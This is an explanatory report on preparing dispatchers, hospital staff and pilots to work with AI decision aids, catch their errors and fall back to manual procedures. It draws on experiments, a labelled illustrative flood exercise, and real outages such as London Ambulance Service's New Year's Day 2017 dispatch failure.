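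Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained people, so some experienced staff may reject wrong advice because they resist algorithms' advice in general.

A small study of autism diagnosis suggests that clinicians who have finished their training may be better than trainees at noticing when software is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real cases each, two with software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right 68.75% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Qualified clinicians were right 56.25% of the time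 when the software was right and 66.67% when it was wrong. The trainees apparently relied on the software heavily, while the qualified clinicians showed no visible benefit from its correct suggestions. The percentages imply that the software was wrong in only ten decisions, so the contrast could easily change in a larger study.

Training with too many errors might push people towards rejecting everything the tool produces. Anthis and colleagues had 577 people use an AI tool to make diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used the tool less, which is sensible if a tool fails half the time. But if trainers plant errors in half the output of a tool that is usually right, trainees may go back to work thinking it fails more often than it does.

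The Berlin experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues had more encouraging results. Students who saw the aid fail once early on trusted it much less at first. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking throughout, looking at 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. They did not take reliably longer to decide. One clear failure followed by a long run of correct output may therefore be better training than a stream of errors.

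The useful amount of suspicion depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose dispatch software suggests priorities for 100 calls and gets 95 right. Before training, a dispatcher rejects 40% of the wrong suggestions and 5% of the right ones. After training, she rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. She catches two more errors but also rejects nine or ten more correct suggestions.

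Catching more errors may still be worth rejecting some good suggestions if a rejection only means asking the caller one more question, but not if it means a dispatcher sends an ambulance to a sprained ankle while someone with chest pain waits. A test after training should therefore include plenty of correct output, and the trainer should count both the errors staff catch and the good suggestions they reject.

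## How can a training programme cover work with the tool, without it and the change between them?

A training programme has to teach staff to use the aid, question its output and work without it. The sequence below first teaches the job as it was done before AI, then adds the aid, makes it fail and restores it. No one seems to have tested the whole sequence with crisis staff. Support for it comes from experiments on single steps, mostly with students and pilots, and from practical reasoning.

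| Step | What a trainee dispatcher does | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided basics | Takes and ranks calls with the software off | Moderate for needing the skill, weak for learning it first |
| 2. Supervised use | Works with the software while a trainer watches what she accepts and what she checks | Weak |
| 3. Planted faults | Meets wrong priorities and missed calls that the trainer has put in | Fairly strong in laboratories, untested in dispatch |
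| 4. Sudden loss | Carries on when the software stops without warning | Moderate, from pilots in simulators |
| 5. Return | Tests the restored software and goes back to it in stages | Reasoning only |

### Why this order

A dispatcher who has never ranked calls has nothing to compare the software's ranking with. Lacking one basic skill also affects many kinds of call. In *PACE*, Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026) generated 500 artificial calls from the 857 checkpoints in a US call centre's training manual. Removing a single skill made an average of 49% of the calls fail their evaluation, because a skill such as finding out whether the patient is conscious matters in cardiac arrests, choking, drowning and overdoses. This figure comes from a calculation about the centre's rules, not from a test of trainees.

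Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave of public safety*, add that an undertrained call-taker may feed bad data into AI tools that the whole agency relies on. This is practitioners' opinion, but it is hard to dispute, because software cannot rank a call properly if nobody asked whether the patient was breathing.

None of this shows that recruits must learn the basics before the aid rather than alongside it. The better reason to teach the basics first is that the centre can then record how well each recruit works unaided and compare later results with that record.

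Recruits next use the tool under supervision, and many centres already have a training period that suits this. In Milwaukee, new operators take an eight-week course and then spend six weeks answering real calls with trainers' support, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). A centre that uses an AI aid could introduce it during a similar period, with the trainer watching whether the recruit considers the caller's words before accepting a suggested priority.

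Someone has to watch because practice alone can make trainees too confident. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers people who supervise ships from shore, warns that simulator training can foster "implicit trust" in automation. It describes a survey in which a quarter of participants were neutral or disagreed when asked whether training had improved how they calibrated their trust. The review calls for frequent emergency tests and training in critical thinking.

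Trainers can plant faults once trainees know what normal output looks like. Before that, a trainee can't easily tell the software's mistake from her own. This step has the best support of the five, because students in the Berlin experiments who had encountered a failure in training were much better at catching another of the same kind.

Sudden loss of the tool comes after planted faults because a planted fault leaves the tool running, so trainees have one new thing to cope with at a time. The order could be reversed without much harm. After trainees have been through every step once, exercises should mix the steps, for reasons that come from research on pilots.

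### Practising on simulated callers

Unaided practice needs callers, and a trainer who plays the caller cannot also coach the trainee. Several US centres now use a language model to play the caller. The trainee can talk to this simulated caller without using an AI aid, so the method suits the first step as well as the later ones.

The fullest account is *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026), which describes a system built with the emergency communications department in Nashville, Tennessee. A trainer chooses one of 57 types of incident, adds circumstances such as severe weather, and picks a caller from 100 combinations of age, mood, language and vulnerability. The trainee answers on ordinary telephone equipment. Software then checks the conversation against 1,651 requirements from the centre's protocols and writes a report. Quality assurance staff compare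 the report with the recording before it goes to the trainers.

In six months, 190 people used the system for 1,120 sessions. (One chart gives 114 trainees for the same sessions, so the 190 may include other staff.) Chen and Ma measured several things:

- **Scoring.** On 1,244 real calls, the automated assessment agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time. The best version that relied on a language model alone managed 87.8%.
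- **Difficulty.** Scores fell by 6.7 percentage points for each unit on an index of complexity. Involving a second department, such as the fire service as well as the police, adds one unit.
- **Disputes.** Of the errors that trainees blamed on the system, 28% turned out to be their own.
- **Persistence.** After the reports began to mention what trainees had done well, the completion rate among people facing very complex calls rose from 76% to 89%.

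Chen and Ma attribute the disputes to stress, but their example allows a simpler explanation. A trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, and the recording showed that they had asked for it but never confirmed the spelling or the cross-streets. The trainee may not have known that the rule required both. A centre also has to keep reading such complaints, because on these figures most of them were not the trainee's mistake.

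The study measured nothing on live calls. Chen and Ma acknowledge that it does not yet show whether practice carries over to them, and they suggest following trainees through certification, retention and reviews of their real calls. A trainee might do well in practice because she has learned how the simulated callers talk or which phrases the software scores well, and this may not help her with a frightened person on a bad line.

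Other evidence on these tools has the same gap. *DispatchMAS* (2025), which describes another medical dispatch simulator, relied on expert ratings and measures of communication quality. In Police1's *The future of the telecommunicator*, the deputy director of a small Michigan centre says simulated callers let new staff practise water rescues, which they might not otherwise meet in training. That is a good reason to use simulated callers, but the centre had trained only two new hires this way.

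Milwaukee may be able to supply the missing evidence. Its new software runs practice calls and will also analyse recordings of every live call, whereas trainers used to review a random selection. The city could randomly assign recruits to practise with either simulated callers or trainers playing callers, for the same number of hours, and compare their live calls over the following months. People who do not know how each recruit trained should do at least some of the scoring, because the software would otherwise be marking recruits on habits it had taught them.

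### Training for surprise

Pilots, like dispatchers, may have to take over from automation without warning. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared how airline pilots recover from a stall (a loss of lift) when they expect it and when it surprises them. Several studies, including this one, have found that pilots handle the same event worse when they don't expect it.

Researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is the body's rapid stress response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expected and what they observe. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more severely startled also processed information more slowly. Software freezes silently, so surprise is probably the greater risk for crisis staff who lose an aid, and studies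 of pilots that mix the two responses apply only partly to them.

Inside Science described an experiment on surprise by Annemarie Landman and other Dutch researchers. The experiment compared ten airline pilots who knew what problems were coming with ten who had to work them out. Both groups flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, unlike the airliners they flew at work, and practised 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed.

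Before each pair of runs, pilots in the predictable group were told what would fail and how to respond, and they practised one kind of failure at a time. For the other group, the researchers varied the wind, the timing and the side that failed, and alternated between kinds of failure. These pilots were told only that something would go wrong. They got the explanation after the first run of each pair, then tried again. Both groups spent about half an hour at the controls.

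The main test combined the practised problems in a new way. One engine slowly lost power during take-off, then the rudder lost most of its effect, and the pilot had to land on a short runway in a crosswind. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air.

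During practice, the pilots in the group with varied runs had taken longer to identify the failures. A trainer who judged the two methods by practice scores would have picked the wrong one, and a dispatch centre that relies on its simulator's scores could make the same mistake.

The pilots also faced an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that gave false readings, and the two groups did not differ reliably in handling it. Varied practice seems to have taught the principles behind engine and rudder failures rather than a general ability to handle surprises. The experiment was small, and because the tests came directly after the practice, it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

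A dispatch centre applying this would vary the software failures as well as the calls. The software might freeze in one exercise, rank a call wrongly in the next and refuse a request in the one after that, at different times and with different people on shift. After the first attempt, the trainer explains what happened and then runs a similar case.

Some airlines also teach a short routine for the moment of surprise. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL. The pilot calms down with a deep breath, observes and calls out the basic readings, outlines what the problem might be, and leads by choosing a plan. Twelve of 24 airline pilots learned the routine, and all 24 then flew four scenarios with unpleasant surprises.

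The trained pilots made better decisions, meeting 60% of the criteria on average compared with 34% in the other group. But they controlled the aircraft less well in the first moments (55% compared with 78%). The groups were equally good at diagnosis. When cargo shifted and pitched the nose up, five of the eight trained pilots with usable recordings began calling out readings before recovering the aircraft, although the researchers had told them to fly first.

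A simpler routine might avoid this. *Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested one, "aviate, breathe, check", on 25 pilots. The routine had no significant effect on stress, effort or performance. Pilots rated it more useful than COOL in one of two scenarios, but the comparison is rough because the COOL ratings came from an earlier experiment that used a different scale.

Pilots do not always remember such routines when they need them. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 239 pilots at a European airline that has taught a similar "reset" since 2017. Of the 217 who had been startled or surprised in flight, 85 (39%) had used it, and most of these found it moderately or very useful. Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which a technique is hardest to apply when it would help most. Only about 7% of the airline's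 pilots answered, and those who liked the method may have been more likely to reply.

A routine for dispatchers would need to put the caller first. If the software freezes while a dispatcher is giving instructions for chest compressions, she keeps giving them and waits until afterwards to take a breath and look around. A colleague can look around in the meantime. Some of the COOL pilots similarly suggested that, in a crew of two, only the pilot who is not flying should call out the readings.

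### Deciding to switch

An agency needs to decide in advance how it will stop using a tool, because it is hard to work out a procedure just after a surprise. Research offers little direct guidance on this, so what follows is mostly reasoning from the failures and experiments already described.

One named person on each shift, normally the duty officer or shift supervisor, should have the authority to order the switch, with a deputy for when that person is busy. Without a single order, some staff may keep using the aid after others have stopped. Even the newest dispatcher may notice something others miss, such as a caller's whisper, so anyone on the shift should be able to call a pause, which means that nobody acts on a particular output until someone has checked it.

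The officer can also order only some functions to be switched off. If the river forecast is wrong but call transcription is fine, the officer can drop the forecast and keep the transcription. After a sign of tampering, it is safer to drop everything the supplier provides.

Preset triggers save time and argument. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (2025) recommends them for escalating a response, for instance when water passes a certain level or when an AI model predicts structural damage above 30% in an area. The same idea suits switching, except that the trigger has to come from outside the aid. A county might use these:

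- The aid has not responded for three minutes.
- Its output contradicts a direct measurement or a crew on the spot, and a phone call confirms the contradiction.
- Staff find two serious errors in one shift.
- It fails a case to which staff already know the answer.
- The supplier or the agency's security staff report a fault or an intrusion.

Weaker signs call for a check before a switch. If believing a wrong forecast would cost an hour of evacuation time, and ringing the forecaster takes five minutes, the call is worth making whenever the chance of an error is above

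5 minutes / 60 minutes ≈ 8%

This counts only delay and treats a minute spent checking as no worse than a minute lost in the evacuation. Even so, it shows that an officer need not think the forecast is probably wrong before she phones to check it.

To work without the tool, staff need information they can reach when the screens fail. A binder or an offline laptop can hold the information that changes slowly: telephone numbers, radio channels, maps with evacuation zones, river levels that call for action, alert templates, and the rules for ranking calls with the reasons behind them. Information about the current situation is harder to keep, because a printed list of open incidents starts to go out of date immediately. If someone prints it every half hour, it will be up to 30 minutes old when the tool fails, and 15 minutes old on average.

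To hand over the tool's work in progress, the person operating it first says aloud which tasks it had finished, half done or not begun. The officer then gives each unfinished task to a person, who repeats it back. Half-done tasks are especially dangerous because a drafted alert may look finished when nobody has sent it, or two people may each send an ambulance to the same call.

After a silent failure, the team also has to find the last output that somebody confirmed, treat every later output as doubtful, and identify the decisions that relied on those later outputs. This is much faster if the incident log marks which entries came from the tool.

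A restored aid needs testing before staff rely on it. They can begin with the known cases described earlier, then repeat the request that exposed the fault. The aid will have no record of what happened while it was off, so someone has to enter the paper log before asking it for a summary. For the next half hour, the team can run the aid alongside the manual method and compare the results. They can then restore its functions one at a time, leaving those that choose actions until last. The officer who ordered the switch to manual work also orders the return, so that everyone changes back together.

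### Who does what

Most of the roles exist already. The duty officer decides, one person operates the aid, one keeps the log and others deal with crews and neighbouring agencies. The new role is keeping an independent picture of the situation.

One staff member works from gauges, radio, telephone and a paper map and does not look at the AI tool's output. Every half hour, she tells the officer what she believes is happening before the tool's operator reads out its summary. If the two accounts differ, somebody finds out why. Because she uses separate sources, she should be a better safeguard than a second person at the same screen, though none of the studies here tested this. When the tool goes offline, her map is also the quickest way for everyone else to catch up.

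Keeping a separate map without the aid takes up one member of staff. An office with only one employee might ask a neighbouring county to give a second view by phone, or the employee might spend two minutes every half hour on their own map before opening the aid. In larger offices, the same person should not keep the map on every shift, because colleagues who never do it will not learn how.

### Illustration: a two-hour flood exercise

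The county, river levels and pass marks in this example exercise are made up and do not come from research. Five people staff an operations centre with an AI aid that forecasts the river, summarises reports and drafts alerts. The plan is to evacuate the Riverside district, which takes an hour, if the river is going to reach 5.0 metres at Mill Bridge. The team knows this is an exercise but not what will happen.

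| Minute | What the trainers feed in | What a good team does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The river stands at 3.6 m and is rising 0.1 m every 20 minutes. The aid works. | Takes up its roles and prints the open incidents |
| 10–35 | The aid produces five correct items. One, a closed motorway, sounds unlikely. | Checks the odd one and uses all five |
| 40 | The river is at 3.8 m and now rises 0.1 m every 10 minutes. A crew upstream radios that the water is coming up fast. | Marks both on the paper map |
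| 45 | The aid forecasts a peak of 4.3 m, so there seems to be no need to evacuate. It is using an upstream reading that froze at minute 20. | Sees that the forecast and the crew disagree, and pauses it |
| 50–65 | A trainer playing the weather service's forecaster expects 5.2 m, but says so only if the team rings. | Drops the forecast, tells everyone and starts on the alert |
| 70 | The aid goes offline. | Switches on the officer's order and hands out the unfinished work |
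| 75–90 | Reports arrive by radio and telephone. One says that a tree has blocked an evacuation road. | Sends the alert by hand, with a route that avoids the tree |
| 95 | The aid comes back with the same frozen reading. | Tests it, finds the fault and leaves the forecast off |
| 105 | The trainers stop the exercise for a 15-minute discussion. | Goes through what each person believed, and when |

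The forecast is plausible because the river is still well below 4.3 metres when it appears. The team can check it with a pencil:

minutes left = (5.0 − current level) / (rise per minute)

At minute 60 the river is at 4.0 metres and rising 0.01 metres a minute, so it will reach 5.0 metres in another 100 minutes, at minute 160. The district needs an hour, so the alert must go out by minute 100. Real rivers do not rise at a constant rate, so this is a rough check and does not replace the forecaster.

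Two observers record times and actions. At minute 60 they also have everyone write down how high the river will get and why, because people can open the right screen without taking in what is on it.

| What the observers score | Mark required |
|---|---|
| The team rejects the forecast and gives a reason from outside the aid | Before minute 70 |
| The alert names its sender, the danger, the area and what people should do | Complete, correct and sent by minute 90 |
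| Nobody bases a decision on the restored aid before testing it | No exceptions |
| The team uses the aid's correct items | At least four of the five |
| Everyone confirms the switch, and each unfinished task has an owner | Within five minutes of the order |
| The incident log continues | No gap longer than ten minutes |

To pass, a team must meet the first three marks and at least two of the others. The first deadline falls at minute 70 because the outage removes the bad forecast. A team that had believed the forecast might then check the gauge, evacuate in time and never realise that the aid had misled it.

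If a team fails, it repeats the part that went wrong on another day, with a different fault. A pass counts for the team rather than for each member, because one alert person can get a team of five through, so people should change roles the next time.

### Too few hours

Centres are short of time for the training they already do. Chen and Ma report that preparing one new call-taker takes up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction and that staffing shortages exceed 25% in many US centres. In the Nashville sessions that Chen and colleagues analysed, reviewing one simulated call and giving feedback took 11.58 minutes on average. If 12 trainees each took 36 calls a day, one trainer would need more than 83 hours to review each day's calls and give feedback.

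Software may relieve some of this. PACE keeps an estimate of each trainee's skills that allows for forgetting, and proposes the next practice calls. Its choices matched those of training officers 95% of the time, and its designers estimate that it could cut the 11.58 minutes to 34 seconds. In their tests, simulated trainees reached competence 19.5% faster than under rival methods, but the gain for real recruits is unknown. Price may be less of an obstacle. Milwaukee pays $64,000 a year for its system, which its director says is a third of the full price.

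The flood exercise takes 14 hours of staff time, counting five players and two observers, so most centres could not run it often. But agencies can fit much of the sequence into training they already hold. In an exercise planned for other reasons, a trainer can falsify one item in the AI tool's summary or switch the tool off for 20 minutes. An office with only half an hour might have its officer draft an evacuation alert with a chatbot. Someone else would put a wrong street name in the draft and take the chatbot away before she finishes.

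### Faults that trainees come to expect

Trainees soon work out that an exercise contains a fault. Inside Science quotes a pilot who says pilots can often guess what is coming in a simulator because the sessions follow a pattern. Vlaskamp and colleagues make a similar point about the research, since pilots expect trouble in a simulator but hardly ever meet it at work. A dispatcher who catches a planted error in training may miss the same error during a normal shift.

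The objection applies to some extent to every exercise. But the pilots with varied practice in Landman's experiment also knew that something would fail, though not what or when, and they still did far better in the new emergency than pilots who knew both. Trainers can go further by running some exercises in which the aid works perfectly throughout. If only one exercise in three contains a fault, trainees can't safely rely on looking for one to pass.

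A more realistic test would introduce faults without warning during a normal shift. These faults must not be introduced in live emergencies, because a false priority could delay an ambulance. A centre could instead use recorded calls with known answers, presented on a separate training screen during a quiet shift. Staff should know beforehand that this may happen, even if they do not know when.

### Losing trust in a useful tool

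Someone who has spent a morning watching an aid fail may stop using it. The Berlin students' trust recovered after a run of correct diagnoses, but an exercise that ends with the aid offline leaves no time for trust to recover. This is another reason to bring the aid back at the end of the sequence, and to follow it with ordinary supervised shifts in which the aid is mostly right.

Trainers also need to say afterwards which faults they planted, or staff may count an invented road closure against the tool for months. In the same discussion, the trainer can compare the planted faults with the tool's real record, such as the share of its suggested priorities that reviewers overturned last month. A dispatcher who knows that the tool gets about one call in twenty wrong, mostly when the line is bad, has reason to accept most of its suggestions but listen again when a caller is faint.

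## How do hospitals, dispatch centres and technology firms rehearse for system failures?

The flood exercise is invented, but hospitals, dispatch centres and technology firms have for years run real downtime drills, in which staff do their normal work with one of their usual systems switched off. That system is nearly always conventional software, such as patient records or a dispatch program, rather than an AI decision aid.

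This limits what staff can learn about AI from the drills. When a ward loses its records, doctors lack facts such as which drugs a patient takes but still make the same kinds of decisions, whereas when it loses only an AI aid, they have the facts but must make decisions that the software used to help with. Record outages therefore provide good evidence about paper forms, communication and recovery, but poor evidence about whether doctors' judgement has faded through using AI.

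### A ward on paper

An electronic health record holds a patient's drugs, allergies, test results and doctors' orders. When it fails, staff first need the most recent copy. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of copy that a London intensive care unit had prepared. If only the records server failed, staff could open an offline chart at any computer on the network. If the whole network failed, they could print charts from designated back-up computers.

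While the computers are down, the ward typically works by hand. A doctor writes a drug order, somebody carries it to the pharmacy, and the nurse signs a paper chart when she gives the dose. The laboratory phones urgent results through or sends them on a slip. No program warns the doctor that a patient is allergic to the drug, so the doctor has to check the chart, which must be accurate. When the computers come back, staff type in everything recorded on paper while new orders keep arriving.

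The London unit worked like this for eight hours after an unplanned failure. Intermittent network faults and the lack of a hospital-wide plan made it harder to work out quickly what had broken. The charts of 47 patients contained 26 medication errors and omitted one allergy. Electronic charts contain errors too, so the outage may not have caused all of them.

Outages also slow hospitals down. At two US hospitals, downtime delayed test results by 62%, and in one Swedish emergency department it was associated with a median increase of 76 minutes in patients' length of stay. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a failure that left a Swedish county with three emergency departments without records for several days. Staff workload rose, but the effect on crowding varied between the departments.

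Laboratory work is also prominent in reports of harm and near misses. Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event while electronic health records were down. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*, 48.7% of these 76 reports involved laboratory orders and results, and 14.5% involved medication. In 46% of the reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital had none.

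People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the 76 cases don't show how often outages go smoothly. The 46% also combines two problems. Some hospitals had no procedure and need to write one. In others, staff didn't follow the existing procedure, and the hospital needs to find out whether they had forgotten it, never learned it or found it unworkable.

### When the computers stay off for weeks

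*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 20-year analysis of Dutch hospitals that included only IT failures that disrupted emergency care. Hospitals resolved 92% of the 39 failures within hours, but every failure closed an emergency department, and 44% affected several hospital sites at once. A hospital that plans to send patients to a neighbour may therefore find that the neighbour has the same problem.

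Disruption from a cyberattack can last much longer. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. After such an attack in 2024 on Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, healthcare organisations went back to paper for weeks or months. An offline chart that is useful for eight hours is of little use in a disruption that long.

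During a cyberattack, hospital staff don't know which machines they can trust. *When all computers shut down* describes a general hospital that halted elective surgery until staff were sure that the attack had not damaged ventilators, monitors or operating rooms. Ambulance services had instructions to take patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere if possible. During the first week, staff wrote orders by hand, reported blood results manually and cancelled most operations. Part of the fallback was to do less, and staff can practise choosing which work to stop.

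Attacks also expose dependencies that nobody had noticed. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes the attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center in October 2020, when the hospital shut down its internet access and patient records. The radiotherapy department lost its telephones, email and all of its patients' contact details. Staff had to ask patients for their details when they arrived for treatments that were no longer taking place. With a printed contact list and a working phone, staff could have saved some of them the journey.

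*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, gives further examples. Ransomware at a French hospital disabled the digital records that showed which instruments were sterile, so surgeons cancelled operations. In South Africa, clinicians used Gmail and social media when their hospital's communication systems failed, which breached data protection rules. Elsewhere, staff lost track of patients when bed monitoring failed, according to social media posts. A drill that switches off only the patient record would not reveal any of these problems.

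Recovery can take time even after the machines work again, because staff have to check them. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a radiotherapy department where 20 patients resumed treatment on the second day, after staff had restored and tested a server. Fewer than ten others waited two weeks to start treatment while staff rebuilt and recommissioned a temporary planning system.

### What hospital drills test

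Hospitals have plenty of advice on preparing for system failures. *EHR Downtime* (2017), by AMC PSO, a patient safety organisation linked to Harvard's hospitals, offers guidelines that institutions may accept, change or reject. *Contingency Planning* (2025) is a checklist for clinicians and other staff to complete together. Yet Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues judged in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) that most hospitals were not adequately prepared.

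Published measurements from drills are rare. Bae and colleagues describe a drill at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea on 3 July 2024. Sixty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, technicians and administrators sat in the hospital's computer room and treated seven simulated patients in a virtual copy of the building. They had no patient records or ordering system, so they prescribed and looked up patients with emergency programs that ran on the hospital's internal messaging.

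All seven patients got from registration to payment in 25 to 47 minutes, and their bills were correct. But the conditions were favourable, because staff had learned to use the emergency programs in advance, the internal network kept working, and 60 people had only seven patients to look after, in a hospital that sees about 3,500 outpatients a day. Without times from a normal day, it's impossible to tell how much the outage slowed the visits. Five facilitators gave the exercise a readiness score of 80%, but their checklist mostly covered whether the software worked.

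Even an easy drill can be worth holding. This one revealed gaps in user permissions and in how the emergency program classified prescriptions, which the hospital can now fix before a real outage.

Bae and colleagues also mention a German exercise that comes closer to a silent failure. Twenty intensive care nurses looked after actors playing patients while researchers altered the readings on the bedside monitors, as an attacker might. Only about 60% of the nurses recognised that something was wrong with the equipment. A nurse who gives a drug because of a false reading makes much the same mistake as the Berlin students who followed a false diagnosis, although the monitors were not AI aids.

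No hospital seems to have published an account of a drill that specifically removed an AI tool. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest because it measured doctors working without AI, but it did so during ordinary examinations, not a rehearsal. None of the hospital drills or outages described here tested what individual staff had forgotten since they last worked on paper, and in many hospitals younger staff have probably never worked on paper.

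### Dispatching with cards and paper

A dispatch centre depends on a computer-aided dispatch system, which records each call, suggests or assigns a crew and tracks where the crews are. Without it, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The call-taker writes the address, the caller's number and the problem on a paper form.
2. She asks the questions on a set of cards, which lead her to a priority. London's cards use the same questions and priorities as its software.
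3. Somebody takes the form to a dispatcher. In Washington, DC, call-takers and dispatchers have sometimes walked slips of paper across the room, as Firehouse's *Criminal Probe of D.C. 9-1-1 Center Underway* reports.
4. The dispatcher looks up which kind of crew to send, then uses a map and a handwritten record of the vehicles to choose one.
5. She reads the details over the radio, and the crew writes them down.
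6. The crew reports by radio when it arrives and when it is free, and someone updates the record.
7. When the software returns, staff enter the forms.

Every manual step takes longer than its electronic version. A Los Angeles deputy quoted in *Los Angeles County Sheriff's Computer Dispatch System Crashes Again* described call-takers writing everything down, dispatchers reading it out and patrols writing it down again. Someone can get a house number wrong at any of these points. During the crash, deputies also could not check number plates from their cars.

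Manual dispatching changes the work of crews as well as dispatchers. Heartland Communications' *D-15 Manual Dispatching (Field Responsibilities)* (2023), written for fire crews in California, requires everyone to monitor a single radio channel at all times. Dispatchers look up the right response in a "Manual Dispatch Book". Back-up alerts reach only pagers, so a firefighter who relies on her phone will miss them. Crews who have never practised this procedure could undo the work of a well-trained control room.

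Taking over dispatch manually without current records is hard, because the dispatcher needs to know where every vehicle is. Fire Engineering's *Maintaining Manual Skills in CAD Operations* mentions one computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system that, when it fails, prints each unit's last known status. Philadelphia had not yet installed CAD when the article was written, but the city's chief dispatcher already planned to keep the manual status boards and retrain staff on them periodically.

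### New Year's Day in London

The best-documented outage here happened at London Ambulance Service, whose dispatch software failed at half past midnight on New Year's Day 2017, the busiest night of the year. According to the service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), a faulty upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped the database from properly clearing deleted items, and the backlog eventually used up the system's capacity.

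Staff switched to cards and paper, which they had regularly trained to use, but could not keep up with the calls. They focused on finding the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to the non-emergency line. Neighbouring ambulance services were also busy and could offer only limited help, so the London service began automatically diverting calls to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them.

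The software was available again within 90 minutes, but returning to normal took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming in. A drill that ends when the software is restored would leave out most of the work staff did that night.

One patient who died may have waited longer because of the number of calls and the manual system. The service could not say whether the delay made a difference, because an inquest had not yet taken place. In its reviews, the service found no other significant effect on patients and credited the extra clinicians on duty for New Year with spotting people who were getting worse as they waited.

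A second event suggests that the number of calls mattered more than the training. On 26 April, the service took the software down overnight for maintenance. The update failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. They answered calls and sent ambulances without measurable delay and diverted nobody.

London expects about 5,000 calls on a normal day, of which 700 to 800 come between midnight and six. If the rest are evenly spread, the daytime rate is

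4,250 calls / (18 hours × 60 minutes) ≈ 4 calls a minute

On New Year's Day, the service regularly gets over 2,500 calls between midnight and six, or about seven a minute. So the paper system probably coped with four calls a minute and failed at seven. The comparison is rough because the April outage was planned and staff had used the cards at least twice since December. Still, it would be useful for every centre to find out the call rate at which its own manual system fails. Above that rate, more practice with the cards may not be enough, and the centre needs a way to send calls elsewhere.

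The reviews did recommend changes to training and to the paper system itself:

- Control room staff and ambulance crews should both have regular refreshers, since the control room depends on information from the crews.
- Laminated cards should remind staff of the minimum they must write on each form. The service had tried this after an earlier outage and found it effective.
- Supervisors should check forms during the outage, so that people can correct their mistakes straight away.
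- Crews should copy each form's number onto the patient's record, so that staff can match the two afterwards.
- Exercises should include other emergencies happening at the same time and a very high volume of calls.

The service had held three planned test outages in 2014 and two in 2015, but the review of outages up to November 2016 lists none for that year. Afterwards, the technical investigation recommended an average of at least 2.5 maintenance outages a year, so that each of the five shifts would get one every two years. Two years is a long time to keep a skill without using it, and a dispatcher who was on leave for her shift's outage would go four years between rehearsals.

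More recent outages have been less thoroughly documented. EMS1 reports that when Baltimore's system went down in June 2025, radio recordings captured confusion among dispatchers, police and firefighters about various calls. Half an hour of recordings is missing from the archive. Police waited more than 40 minutes for medics to reach a man who later died, but it was unclear how much the outage contributed.

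### Planned failures in technology firms

Unlike hospitals and dispatch centres, technology firms can often break a system on purpose without endangering anyone. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, publishes instructions for a "game day", an exercise in which a team responds to a simulated failure (AWS, 2020).

The organisers choose a system and invite everyone who works with it, from developers to business managers. They base the simulated events on past failures, known weaknesses or seasonal peaks in demand. Someone from operations runs the simulation, and at least one observer watches how people use the communication tools and whom they contact. London's planners might have caught their problem just by simulating a seasonal peak.

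A simpler exercise needs only two people and an old incident. One engineer, who knows what happened, plays the system. The other says what she would check next, and the first tells her what she would have seen, until she works out the cause. According to DZone, Google recommends role-playing solved incidents in this way to keep responders' skills from fading. A dispatch supervisor could do the same with the centre's worst system failure of the past year.

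In the DZone article, the engineer also replays old incidents to test an AI assistant before relying on it. He checks whether it finds the right evidence without mistaking a coincidence for a cause, stays within the right part of the system, and avoids leaking passwords or overloading a service already under strain. These replays test the tool, but the same incidents could also test people if one engineer solved them with the assistant and another without it.

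### Engineers who ask the AI first

Some on-call engineers now depend on AI a great deal. At Anthropic, Claude is the first responder when the software that builds and tests the company's code breaks down. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, one of its engineers reports that Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, a median of 14 minutes after the incident opened. (The article also promotes the product.)

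The article doesn't explain what the engineers do when Claude is unavailable, as it was for part of the morning of 3 September. They may be better off than most teams because Claude's instructions are ordinary text files. One file runs to 617 lines and records every step the engineer takes when he investigates a particular kind of bug. A colleague could follow it by hand, though more slowly, if she had practised finding and reading it.

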